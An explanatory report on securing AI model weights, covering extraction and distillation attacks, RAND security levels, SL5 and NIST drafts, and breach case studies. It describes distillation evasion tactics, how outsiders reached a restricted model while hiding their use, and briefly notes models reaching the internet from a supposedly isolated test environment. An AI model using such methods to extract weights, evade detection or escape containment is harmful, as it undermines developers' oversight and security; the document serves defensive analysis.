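Large language models have many layers, and no such shortcut is known for all of them. The last layer is easier to recover because it only multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways. Someone who collects enough complete lists of scores can work out those ways, which reveals W up to a choice of coordinates. According to Brown and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues recovered the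 final layer of a model in 2024 without any training.

The final layer is a small part of the model. If it takes in 8,192 internal numbers and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, which are plausible sizes, W has about a billion parameters, or 0.06% of a model with 1.8 trillion. A thief couldn't run the model with those parameters alone. The developer can make extraction harder by returning text instead of scores, or by adding a little random noise to the scores, as RAND recommends. RAND's experts agreed that they were very uncertain how feasible such attacks are, now or in the future.

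### Distillation

Distillation also needs only a customer account, though the attacker has to ask a very large number of questions to get enough answers to train another model. A billion tokens of answers is only about 4.5 gigabytes of text, and it leaves through the public interface as normal output. A limit designed to stop the theft of terabytes would not stop this. Brown and colleagues say that models distilled this way typically perform significantly worse than the originals.

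In September 2026, three US agencies (the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency) warned that Chinese companies were distilling US companies' AI models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

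According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, and switch to another route when one is blocked. They use intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around restrictions on access from China. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of engineers.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason for caution about which models DeepSeek used to train which of its own.

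The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, some of Fable 5's capabilities are now in a file that anyone can download, and this didn't require stealing Fable 5's weights. The advisory doesn't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from that data.

The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with other companies, and subtly change their answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately. It also describes sending suspects to a less capable model without telling them. An innocent heavy user could then get worse answers without knowing why, and the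 agencies say distillers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

Withdrawing a model from service stops new extraction and distillation through its public interface, even if the weights remain in active storage. People who have already collected the model's answers can still train on them. Outsiders cannot collect answers for distillation from a model that the developer has never offered to customers, but its weights are still open to theft from any machine on which staff run it.

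## What do security standards and developers' policies require of stored weights?

The rules in security standards for model weights mostly depend on the strength of the expected attacker or the capability of the model. The standards seldom set different rules for copies that no running system needs. The clearest exception is SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale, at which a developer would keep all weights except those in production use on an isolated network.

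### RAND's storage rules, level by level

The scale comes from RAND's 2024 study. For each level, RAND names the strongest attacker that a system should stop and lists the measures it considers the minimum for doing so. Each level also requires the measures of all the levels below it. RAND offers the lists as information for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

At SL1, which concerns amateur attackers, the developer keeps weights inside the company, encrypts them as best it can, controls access to them and logs who uses them. A cloud provider's ordinary data centre is secure enough for this level.

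SL2 should stop most professional attackers who make only a moderate effort or aren't specifically targeting the developer. It requires the developer to store weights only on servers, keep every encryption key in a key management system, never send weights over public or unencrypted connections, and track copies across its network. SL2 is the first level whose rules clearly affect old copies, because a forgotten checkpoint on a laptop breaks them regardless of its age. Its measures aren't meant to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

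SL3, which is meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders, requires the developer to manage weights centrally and store them on dedicated devices. Staff must access the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security. A separate archive for retired models, with its own keys and administrators, could be one of those layers. But RAND's list doesn't require an archive, and a developer could apparently meet it with active and retired models in the same central store.

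SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year. The developer isolates the machines that store weights, gives them fewer ways to communicate and uses hardware to limit how fast they can send data out. At this level, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and asks for four independent layers.

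SL5 concerns the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most. RAND expects systems at the lower levels to be likely to stop their attackers, but at SL5 it requires only a plausible claim that they are. The developer needs eight independent layers and a completely isolated network, with transfer rules so strict that even approved staff couldn't take large amounts of data out of the room.

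To illustrate what doubling the layers might achieve, if an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through two is 9%, through four 0.8%, and through eight less than 0.01%. This holds only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker with that administrator's login can bypass them all.

### The exception for production use

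RAND exempts production models from the isolated network because it judges that developers couldn't yet support them at SL5 without more research and development. The resulting design has two tiers. The isolated tier would hold research copies, which are in use, as well as old checkpoints, backups and retired models, so the boundary doesn't separate active from archival storage.

Like any archive, the isolated side would protect retired and withheld models, but not a model that still has a copy in production.

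RAND also recommends an irrecoverable key policy at SL5, under which the developer has no alternative way in and no system for retrieving a lost key. This prevents "break glass" emergency access to the archive, but a developer that loses the key to a retired model may lose the model too, since no working copy exists elsewhere. Secret sharing would reduce that risk, though under a strict reading of the policy, the spare share might count as a means of retrieval.

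RAND's overview of the security levels has no separate category for checkpoints or retired models. It mentions backup tools once, at SL1, among the measures for assets other than weights. The general rules for weights presumably apply to every copy, so a developer would have to guard its backups at least as carefully as its working models. But below SL5, the overview gives no reason to separate backups from working models.

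### How many people should have access?

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people a developer should authorise to access weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts the number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's own limits are 20 people who can copy a whole model and perhaps 50 accounts for researchers who run their own code on a connected machine.

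One reason to authorise few people is that each additional person adds risk. Suppose that each authorised person has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or letting an attacker take over their account, and that these events are independent. The chance of at least one is 2% a year with 20 people, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Requiring two people to approve each action would lower all of these figures.

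Some experts objected to limiting access to active weights to a small number of people, because researchers and engineers need access to do their work. RAND suggests that restricted software interfaces can ease this conflict. An archive mostly avoids it. If staff retrieve a model only a few times a year, five or ten people can handle the requests, and those experts would have less reason to object.

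The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed over details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker to claiming that no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states.

If the first group is right, a developer that isolates its archive from all networks is spending money on protection it doesn't need. If the second is right, the archive would still keep out criminals but not a determined state. RAND's levels can't show which group is right, because they rest on expert judgement and not on a record of attacks against systems built to each level. The most controversial measures were those that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most. Isolating an archive reduces both only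 slightly, so that objection is weaker against it, but doubts about whether isolation works apply to an archive as much as to any other system.

### From levels to controls

RAND has since turned one of its levels into controls that a developer can put in place one at a time. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, contains 262 controls against organised crime and insiders. They address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND estimates that a developer could implement the controls in six to twelve months.

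RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Thiergart and colleagues based their SL5 draft on the same catalogue. NIST (2026) put both proposals on the agenda for a session on standards and guidelines at a workshop on AI data centre security.

The catalogue's existing controls for stored copies of any kind of data also apply to archives. CP-9 requires an organisation to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its backups. CP-6 requires alternate storage sites to have protection equivalent to the primary site's. A developer that followed both would avoid Uber's mistake of keeping backups in a less secure environment.

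Two stores can have equivalent protection without being separate, since both may accept the same administrator's login. An optional addition to CP-6 comes closer to tier separation because it calls for enough distance between the sites that one threat is less likely to affect both. Organisations often apply it to guard against fires and floods, and a store in another city can do that while sharing every password with the first.

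### The SL5 draft and its weight enclaves

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and hardware. For most other controls, it relies on existing government baselines, which the group plans to map to SL5 in later versions.

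The strictest rules apply to "covered models", which are frontier models above a capability threshold that the developer sets. Thiergart and colleagues give no rule for when a model stops being covered, so a developer might decide that a retired model no longer counts as frontier and move its weights to ordinary storage. That would be reasonable for a model that free alternatives have overtaken, but not for one that the developer withheld because of a dangerous ability. It is also unclear which checkpoints are covered. A checkpoint from the last days of training would probably exceed the threshold, while one from halfway through might not.

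Only software that the developer has tested and signed can run in a weight enclave, and staff can't write and run code there interactively. No part of the air-gapped network around the enclaves is publicly accessible, so it can't host a public service. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer whose most valuable models do AI research inside the company. Like RAND in 2024, they therefore leave the copies that serve the public outside the strongest protection.

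The draft contains no specific rule for checkpoints, backups or retired models, but its general rules limit where a covered model's archive could be kept. Covered weights may be stored only in a "Red Zone", a hardened area modelled on the rooms where the US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Wireless devices are forbidden. Two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else.

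The most relevant rule for tapes in a vault requires guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible outside containers, and within fifteen if it is in approved containers in an unoccupied room. A thief could take a tape from an ordinary cupboard in much less than fifteen minutes, so the longer limit is adequate only if the approved container can keep a thief out for that long.

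Enclaves in different buildings can't have a direct network connection, and the limit on outgoing data would delay a legitimate copy as much as a theft. If the developer keeps its archive in a separate enclave, staff will therefore have to carry models in and out on encrypted physical media.

Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise sensitive operations on weights, at least one of them a custodian with the highest level of vetting. For physical media, they ask only for encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards". They are much more specific about network links between buildings, which need at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, each certified to a named US standard. An isolated archive would depend most on physical media, which is one of the less detailed parts of the draft.

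A developer could also keep archived and active copies of covered models in the same enclave. An intruder would reach both, but the limit on outgoing data would apply to all the models together, so the old ones wouldn't give the intruder a faster way to steal weights. If the limit works, a separate archive adds little protection against theft over the network, though it would still help if the limit failed or if someone inside the building tried to carry a disk away. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet set numerical limits, and they warn that the method assumes a model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

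An archive could probably meet these rules sooner than an active store, because archived encrypted files need no accelerators until somebody retrieves them. The draft requires accelerators that can protect weights from physical attack and even from the host server, and Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial chips fall short. Chip makers need years to add such features.

Vetting is a problem for both active and archival storage. Thiergart and colleagues would rescreen custodians every 13 months and interview people who know them, but they leave open whether a private company can vet staff well enough against the most capable states without government help. An archive with only a few custodians would at least reduce the number of people the developer could misjudge.

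### Running models in a sealed data centre

RAND's 2026 design for secure inference data centres covers the production copies of the weights that its 2024 SL5 rules exempted. The data centres would use the data diodes described earlier and meet SL5 with as few purpose-built features as possible.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time. It now believes that developers can build these centres with proven technologies, but it also urges them to begin detailed design and prototyping. Its confidence therefore rests on engineering judgement rather than tests of a finished site. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An ordinary public chatbot would still run elsewhere, where a thief could take its weights.

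RAND's summary of the design has no rules for backups or retired models. The design is not meant to cover training checkpoints, because its centres run models that are already trained. The developer would still hold the original weights at the site where it trained the model. Unless the developer protected or erased that copy to the same standard, a thief could steal it without entering the sealed centre.

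### NIST's draft on AI data centres

The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, published in July 2026, is at an earlier stage than the SL5 draft. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, describes new threats, and gives basic recommendations. NIST intends it as groundwork for later security guidelines and accepted public comments until 25 September 2026. Companies are not required to follow it.

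Guo and Tomlinson describe storage tiers for hot, warm and cold data, but for reasons of performance, capacity and cost. They recommend object storage, a cheap system that handles very large collections, for backups among other uses. They don't suggest different keys or administrators for the cold tier.

A failed machine can stop a training run that has lasted weeks, so developers often save checkpoints from which they can restart. Guo and Tomlinson discuss how to do this efficiently, but not how long to keep the files or who may read them afterwards. More frequent checkpoints make training more reliable, but also leave more copies of the weights to guard unless the developer deletes them.

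They recognise that part of this problem is unsolved. They call it very important to work out separate security requirements for raw data, intermediate data and finished models, and list this among the challenges for future guidelines. The July draft sets no rule for archived weights, but a later version could put old checkpoints and retired models in categories of their own.

Some of its recommendations would help an archive anyway. Records of who opened each version of a model can reveal unusual access, especially when nobody should be opening that model. Data transfer nodes need monitoring and logs, and high-security centres can limit how fast data passes through them. Guo and Tomlinson mention physical air gaps too, but as a way to keep training data untainted and legally compliant.

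They also describe how Microsoft is building data centres in different places and connecting them with dedicated fibre to train one model together. This conflicts with the SL5 draft, because its rules for weight enclaves would prevent such a link from carrying a covered model's weights fast enough. A developer would have to give up that way of training or accept weaker protection for active weights, but its archive could follow the SL5 rules in either case.

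### What developers have said about storage

In 2024, RAND noted that several developers had published policies promising security in proportion to a model's risk, often by naming the attackers that the model should withstand. At that time, the policies contained no concrete plans for security measures. Such a policy could commit a developer to protecting a model from criminals without specifying whether the model's old checkpoints should be stored separately.

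Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for the lifetime of the company, but that promise doesn't cover who can access them. It has also proposed Confidential Inference, a form of confidential computing in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read the data. Anthropic describes this as one component it can use in a broader effort to secure models like Claude. It would protect active copies while they run, but it would protect archived copies only when they are retrieved and a machine has to decrypt them.

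OpenAI said in 2023 that it did not distribute unreleased weights beyond itself and Microsoft, but that statement doesn't describe how the two companies store them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements therefore don't show whether either developer keeps retired or withheld models in a separate archive.

People responsible for security at the leading developers know about the stricter proposals. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy head of information security, OpenAI's head of information security and a former head of information security at Google DeepMind for their contributions. They add that being listed doesn't necessarily mean endorsement. The list is also not evidence that any of these companies has built a weight enclave.

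### Checking what developers do

When RAND (2024) announced its original study, the measures it said developers should take first included centralising all copies of weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. None of the measures was in wide use at the time, although RAND thought developers could implement them all within a year. In a 2026 framework for protecting the research ideas behind AI models, RAND suggests that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the practices its lower levels require, but this is a guess and not the result of inspections.

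Other accounts are less favourable. The speaker in *Security* said that developers sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would break the SL2 rule that weights stay on servers. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at frontier developers don't reach SL5. A report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, concluded that neither data centres nor AI developers could prevent a state from stealing weights. The consultancy drew partly on conversations with insiders, who may know more than outsiders but whose claims are hard to verify.

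An independent test would be better evidence than a promise or an anonymous criticism. RAND's security levels include such tests. SL2 requires external reviews, and SL3 adds an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code and tests its defences against insiders. At SL4, the developer has people and automated tools try to take the weights out of its systems.

To test an archive against the stolen login considered earlier, the developer could place a dummy model in it, give outside testers an active-store administrator's login, and see whether they could obtain the file. The dummy could stay there afterwards as a decoy, another measure RAND recommends at SL3. Nobody would have a legitimate reason to open it, so any attempt to read it would be a warning.

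A general security certificate for the data centre is poor evidence that stored weights are protected. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the standards behind such certificates commonly don't define weights or checkpoints as critical data, so an auditor who applies them may never ask about the archive.

Even under the SL5 draft, the developer would certify its own protected areas, through its chief security officer or the site manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A developer can sincerely but wrongly believe that its systems are isolated, as OpenAI did in July 2026 about the test environment from which its models reached the internet.

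The table sets out what each document requires. For RAND's levels, it lists the measures that each one adds to those below it.

| Document | Active copies | Archival copies | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL2 | On servers only, with managed keys | Same rules as active copies | Encrypted, never over public channels |
| RAND, SL3 | Central storage on dedicated devices, used through restricted software | Same rules as active copies | Approval by several people for full copies |
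| RAND, SL4 | Isolated storage with hardware limits on output | Same rules as active copies | Specialised hardware for every external interface |
| RAND, SL5 | Completely isolated network, except for production use | Completely isolated network | Too restricted for anyone to take out large amounts |
| SL5 draft (Thiergart and colleagues) | Weight enclaves on an air-gapped network, for covered models | No specific rule; covered weights must stay in a Red Zone | Encrypted physical media above the output limit; two people authorise |
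| RAND, secure inference data centres | Strictly partitioned sites for running trained models | No rule in the summary | Data diodes and formally verified protocols |
| NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson) | Monitoring, strict identity checks and confidential computing | No specific rule; cold storage is a matter of performance and cost | Monitored and logged transfer nodes, with optional rate limits |

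## Have leaks come from live systems or from stored copies?

Known leaks have come from both live systems and stored copies. Intruders have taken large amounts of data from backups, but the cases documented in most detail involve customer records and intelligence files, not AI models. The three best-known leaks of model weights came from a company's working repositories and from copies that developers had given to outsiders. A separate archive would probably not have prevented any of them. The backup cases are still useful to AI developers because they show which kinds of separation fail.

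### Backups that one key could open

*In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, a 2018 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, describes how intruders downloaded 16 files from Uber's Amazon S3 cloud storage in October and November 2016. Uber kept full and partial backups of its databases there. An engineer had left an access key for this storage in code in a private repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Uber's engineers opened the repository through their individual GitHub accounts, and Uber didn't prohibit reusing passwords or require a second login factor. The intruders said they got into the repository with passwords exposed in other companies' breaches.

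The files contained about 25.6 million names with email addresses, 22.1 million names with mobile numbers and 607,000 names with driving licence numbers. Uber had collected nearly all of this data before July 2015 and stored it in unencrypted database backups. It learned of the theft around 14 November 2016, a month after the downloads began, when one of the intruders wrote to demand a six-figure payment.

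RAND describes these backups as separate from Uber's production systems, but the FTC alleges that they were separate only in location. According to the FTC, one key opened the store, and the files inside needed no further key. If Uber had encrypted the backups under a key that its ordinary programs couldn't use, the intruders would have downloaded 16 unreadable files. The FTC's claims are allegations, but the case for a second key doesn't depend on who was careless, which is disputed.

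The same Uber storage had leaked in May 2014, when an intruder took a file with the names and licence numbers of more than 100,000 drivers, using a key that an engineer had posted publicly on GitHub. Uber didn't notice until September. All its programs and engineers then shared one key with full control over everything in the store. According to the FTC, Uber stopped relying on that shared key around the time it discovered the breach, but two years later it still hadn't encrypted the backups and still let programs connect without a second factor.

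### Separate keys in one person's account

LastPass, which makes a password manager, had separated its backups much more thoroughly, but they were still stolen. According to *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, LastPass ran its live service from physical data centres and used Amazon's cloud only for backups. Reading the backups required both an access key for the cloud storage and an encryption key. LastPass stored the encryption key in encrypted form in a code repository. Four senior employees kept the key that decrypted it in their work password vaults.

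The theft went as follows:

1. In August 2022, an intruder took over a software developer's laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. These included the encryption key, still in encrypted form.
2. On 12 August, an intruder got into a senior engineer's home computer through a known flaw in Plex, a media-streaming program, and installed software that recorded what the engineer typed.
3. The recording captured the engineer's master password. A stolen cookie, which marked the intruder's device as trusted, bypassed the second login factor.
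4. The engineer's work vault contained both of the missing pieces, the cloud access key and the key that unlocked the encryption key.
5. Between 19 August and 22 September, the intruder copied the backup database.

The ICO could not confirm that the same attacker was behind both break-ins.

LastPass noticed the first break-in on 11 August and replaced the cloud access keys between 16 and 18 August. But the intruder opened the engineer's vault again on 19, 20 and 22 August and could collect the new keys. LastPass left the encryption key unchanged because it believed the copy in the stolen code was still safely encrypted.

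LastPass took much longer to notice the second break-in. On 15 October, Amazon's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity. LastPass's security staff couldn't explain it and emailed a list where all but one of the recipients worked for a sister company. After some confusion about who should investigate, the security operations team learned of the alert on 2 November, 75 days after the copying began. The theft of the backup was confirmed on 15 December. The ICO says about 1.6 million UK customers were affected, and it fined the company £1.2 million.

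The separation made the theft harder, because a login to one developer's laptop wasn't enough. It failed because one person's account contained everything else the thief needed, and that person opened it on a home computer. A dedicated machine for work on the backups would have blocked this route. So would splitting the key among several of the four employees, provided that each kept their share away from the cloud access key. An enforced delay of three or seven days would have helped less. The alert took 18 days to reach the right team, so a notice that someone had asked to read the backups might have gone unnoticed in the same mailing list until the delay had ended.

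The backup also contained customers' stored passwords, but they were encrypted with keys that each customer's device calculated from a master password LastPass never received. The ICO saw no evidence that the thief had read any of them. This protection depends on the strength of the master password, because somebody who has the file can keep guessing for years without LastPass noticing. The default settings at the time slowed each guess by requiring 100,100 rounds of calculation.

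An AI developer can encrypt archived weights with a random 256-bit key that nobody could guess. But it can't avoid holding the key as easily as LastPass, whose customers held their own keys. Some of the developer's staff must hold the key if it wants to open the archive again, and a thief can target them as the intruder targeted the LastPass engineer.

### Backups within reach of the live machine

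The CIA's loss of its hacking tools shows that keeping live and stored copies behind the same air gap doesn't separate them from each other. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began releasing documents and some source code under the name Vault 7. They came from DevLAN, an air-gapped network with fewer than 200 users, where CIA programmers built the tools. The programmers shared documents through Confluence, an internal wiki, and kept their code in a separate system called Stash.

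A US court later convicted Joshua Schulte, one of the programmers, of the theft. The record of his second trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2022), is clear about the role of backups. Patrick Leedom, a forensic expert who testified for the government, traced the published material to a backup of Confluence from 3 March 2016. His testimony there and at the first trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2020), gives the following sequence:

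1. On 15 April 2016, Schulte opened an administrator session on the server that ran Confluence as a virtual machine.
2. On 16 April, administrators changed the passwords for both Confluence and the server. They first took a snapshot of Confluence, which is a saved copy of a virtual machine's complete state, in case the change caused problems. They did not remove Schulte's personal login key from the server, and his session stayed open.
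3. On 20 April, he returned Confluence to the snapshot, which dated from before the password change, and so regained administrator access to it.
4. During the next hour or so, he copied the backup.
5. He returned Confluence to its current state, which wiped out the record of what he had done there, and deleted log files from the server.

The administrators had made the change because Schulte had been giving himself privileges that his managers had withdrawn, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*. He used one stored copy, the snapshot, to regain his access and another, the backup, to get the files.

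The lawyers disagreed about how much access the theft required. A court filing in emptywheel's *Steve Bellovin Weighs In on the Schulte Mistrial Request* (2020) disputes the government's claim that one of Schulte's colleagues could not have reached the backups without administrator privileges for the software suite that included Confluence. It argues that an ordinary username and password for the Confluence machine were enough. If that is right, the backups were no better protected than the live system, and even on the government's account, the live system's administrators could reach them. Separate administrators for the backups would have helped in either case, because Schulte's access came entirely from his work on the live servers.

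Schulte's first trial ended with convictions only for contempt of court and false statements. Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023) reports that a second jury convicted him of espionage and computer hacking, and that a judge mostly upheld that verdict.

The CIA learned of the loss only because WikiLeaks announced it almost 11 months later. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that the thief took at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. The range is wide because the CIA didn't monitor user activity on DevLAN. The network also had no effective controls on removable media, so the air gap did little to stop somebody in the building from carrying files out. Users shared administrator passwords and could open old data indefinitely.

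The CIA judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold folder", a store on the same network that held the final versions of all the tools. It reasoned that the folder was better protected, that its size of several terabytes made it harder to take out, and that WikiLeaks was publishing material from Stash even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to testing two stores against the same insider, who seems not to have taken the contents of the better-protected one. But the CIA was inferring what WikiLeaks had from what it had published by October 2017. The Justice Department later said that Schulte stole the entire archives of the unit's tool development, and 34 terabytes would be more than enough to include the Gold folder. Even if the folder wasn't stolen, it isn't clear whether its access controls or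 its size protected it. The difference matters for model weights because they are large wherever a developer keeps them, so any protection from size wouldn't depend on separate storage.

### One link to a whole account

Microsoft researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data when they published image-recognition models. Their GitHub repository included a link to the cloud storage account that held the model files. The security company Wiz found that the link gave access to the whole account, as it describes in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Besides the models, the account held as much private data as 24 models the size of Kimi K3 would take up. This included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

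The link contained a shared access signature, a code that grants access to anyone who has the link. Its creator can limit it to one file, to reading only and to a few hours. This one gave full control over everything in the storage account, and after its first expiry date somebody extended it to 2051. Wiz explains that Microsoft's cloud kept no record of such links being created, so an administrator who checked the account would have seen it listed as private.

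The link was public from July 2020 until Wiz reported it in June 2023. Microsoft (2023) says that its scanning system had already detected the link but that the finding was wrongly classed as a false alarm. It also says that the data belonged to two former employees and that the exposure put no customer data or other internal services at risk. Neither company reports that anyone else used the link, so no theft is known. Wiz points out that using such a link leaves a trace only if the owner has turned on logging for that account.

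Keeping the public files in a separate storage account would have cost little, and Wiz says it could have limited the exposure, because even an overly permissive link would then have given access only to files that were already public. This matters for developers that release some models and keep others private, because an old private checkpoint can easily end up in the same account as a published one.

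The case also shows how a stored copy can endanger live systems. Someone who found the workstation backups could have tried the passwords in them on other systems. Because the link allowed changes, an intruder could also have replaced the published models with malicious files. The models were in a format that can run code when opened, so the replacements could have harmed anyone who downloaded them.

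### Leaks of model weights

NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures, had its image models stolen in October 2022. It said that an intruder had broken into its GitHub account and other repositories, and the models and source code soon spread over file-sharing networks. NovelAI had launched its image generator only days before, and customers were using the models, so the company couldn't have kept them only in an archive. In its statement, NovelAI did not say whether the intruder took the files that its servers were using or other copies kept by developers. If the intruder took developers' copies, deleting them beforehand would have closed this route, but the copies on the servers would have remained.

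Meta's LLaMA weights most likely leaked from a copy that Meta had sent to someone outside the company. In February 2023, Meta announced the four LLaMA language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, a link to the files appeared on the online forum 4chan. Meta never publicly identified who leaked them, but nothing suggests that anyone broke into its own storage.

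The source of the third leak is clearer. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a quantised version of an older Mistral model and said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark. The leak would still have happened if Mistral had moved its own copies of the model to secure archival storage.

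Sharing weights adds copies that the developer can't guard. If each outside recipient independently had a 1% chance per year of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% a year with 20 recipients and about 95% with 300. Dividing the developer's own storage into tiers would change neither figure. The developer would do better to give outsiders access through an interface, or to run the model for them on machines from which they can't copy it.

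These three cases aren't a complete list of weight leaks, and the latest is from January 2024. They can't show whether anyone stole weights in 2025 or 2026, when models were far more capable and developers had more reason to protect them.

### Using a model without holding its weights

A more recent breach at Anthropic involved access to a model rather than a leak of its weights. In April 2026, a small group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relays a Bloomberg story, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors already had some access to the company's services. The group guessed where the model was online from the names Anthropic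 had used for earlier models, which they knew from a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. They then used the model only for simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

On this account, the group could send questions to Mythos and read the answers, but did not have the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the group's access by closing the route, which would not have worked if the group had copied the weights. The group might have kept the model's answers and, with enough of them, could have tried distillation, but Tom's Hardware describes nothing on that scale. An archive would have made no difference because the group reached the model through a running service.

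The way they found it matters for storage. Because one company named its systems predictably, data stolen from another company helped them locate those systems. A developer that labels its archived models in the same way as its live ones similarly helps an intruder find the archived copies.

### What the incidents can't show

The four backup cases can't show that backups leak more often than live systems, because they were selected for involving backups or other stored files. Measuring the difference would require a count of all breaches by the type of copy taken, and a count of how many copies of each type existed. Nobody publishes either count for model weights.

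These four cases are better evidence of how separation fails. Nobody had to break the encryption on a backup in any of them. The intruders at Uber had a working key, and those at LastPass had a complete set of keys. Schulte used a session that the administrators had left open, and anyone who found Microsoft's link could have used it as it was. A developer that takes these cases as a warning about its archive should check who holds valid credentials before it buys stronger encryption.

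Many thefts may never become known. Uber heard about its breach from an extortionist, the CIA from a publisher and Microsoft from outside researchers. Of the four, only LastPass learned of its loss from an alert on its own systems, and by then the copying had finished. The CIA's task force acknowledged that if the thief had passed the files to a hostile state and nobody had published them, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

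Organisations also have reasons to keep breaches quiet. Uber paid its attackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws responsibly, and didn't tell the affected customers for a year. It also failed to tell the FTC, which was investigating its data security at the time.

There is also no record of how many archives have avoided theft, because the leading developers haven't said which of them keep separate archives, or for how long. Suppose ten developers had each kept an archive of retired models for three years, with no known thefts. If each archive had a 0.5% risk of theft per year, the chance of such a clean record would be about 86%. If the risk were 5%, it would still be about 21%. If only half of all thefts became known, the chances of seeing no thefts would rise to about 93% and 47%. A clean record on this scale would therefore be weak evidence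 that archives are safer than active storage.

| Case | Copy involved | Amount | Time until discovery | Separation at the time | Would more separation have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2016 | Database backups in cloud storage | 16 files, including 25.6 million names and email addresses | One month | Separate place, but one key and no encryption | Yes, with a second key that ordinary programs couldn't use |
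| LastPass, 2022 | Cloud backups | Records of 1.6 million UK customers | 75 days | Separate site and keys, but one employee could open everything | Yes, with a split key and dedicated machines |
| CIA (Vault 7), 2016 | Backup of an internal website | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Almost 11 months | Air gap around the whole network, none between live system and backup | Yes, with separate administrators |
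| Microsoft, found in 2023 | Workstation backups and other private files | 38 terabytes exposed | Almost three years | None between public and private files | Yes, with a separate account for public files |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Models in company repositories | Image models and source code | Days | Not known | Probably not, as the models were in service |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Probably a copy sent to an approved researcher | Four models | About a week after Meta announced the models | Irrelevant to copies held outside | No |
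| Mistral's Miqu, 2024 | Copy held by a customer | One model | Not known; public once uploaded | Irrelevant to copies held outside | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | None; outsiders used the running model | No weights reported taken | Not known | Irrelevant to access through a service | No |

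## What else does an archive protect, and should old weights be kept at all?

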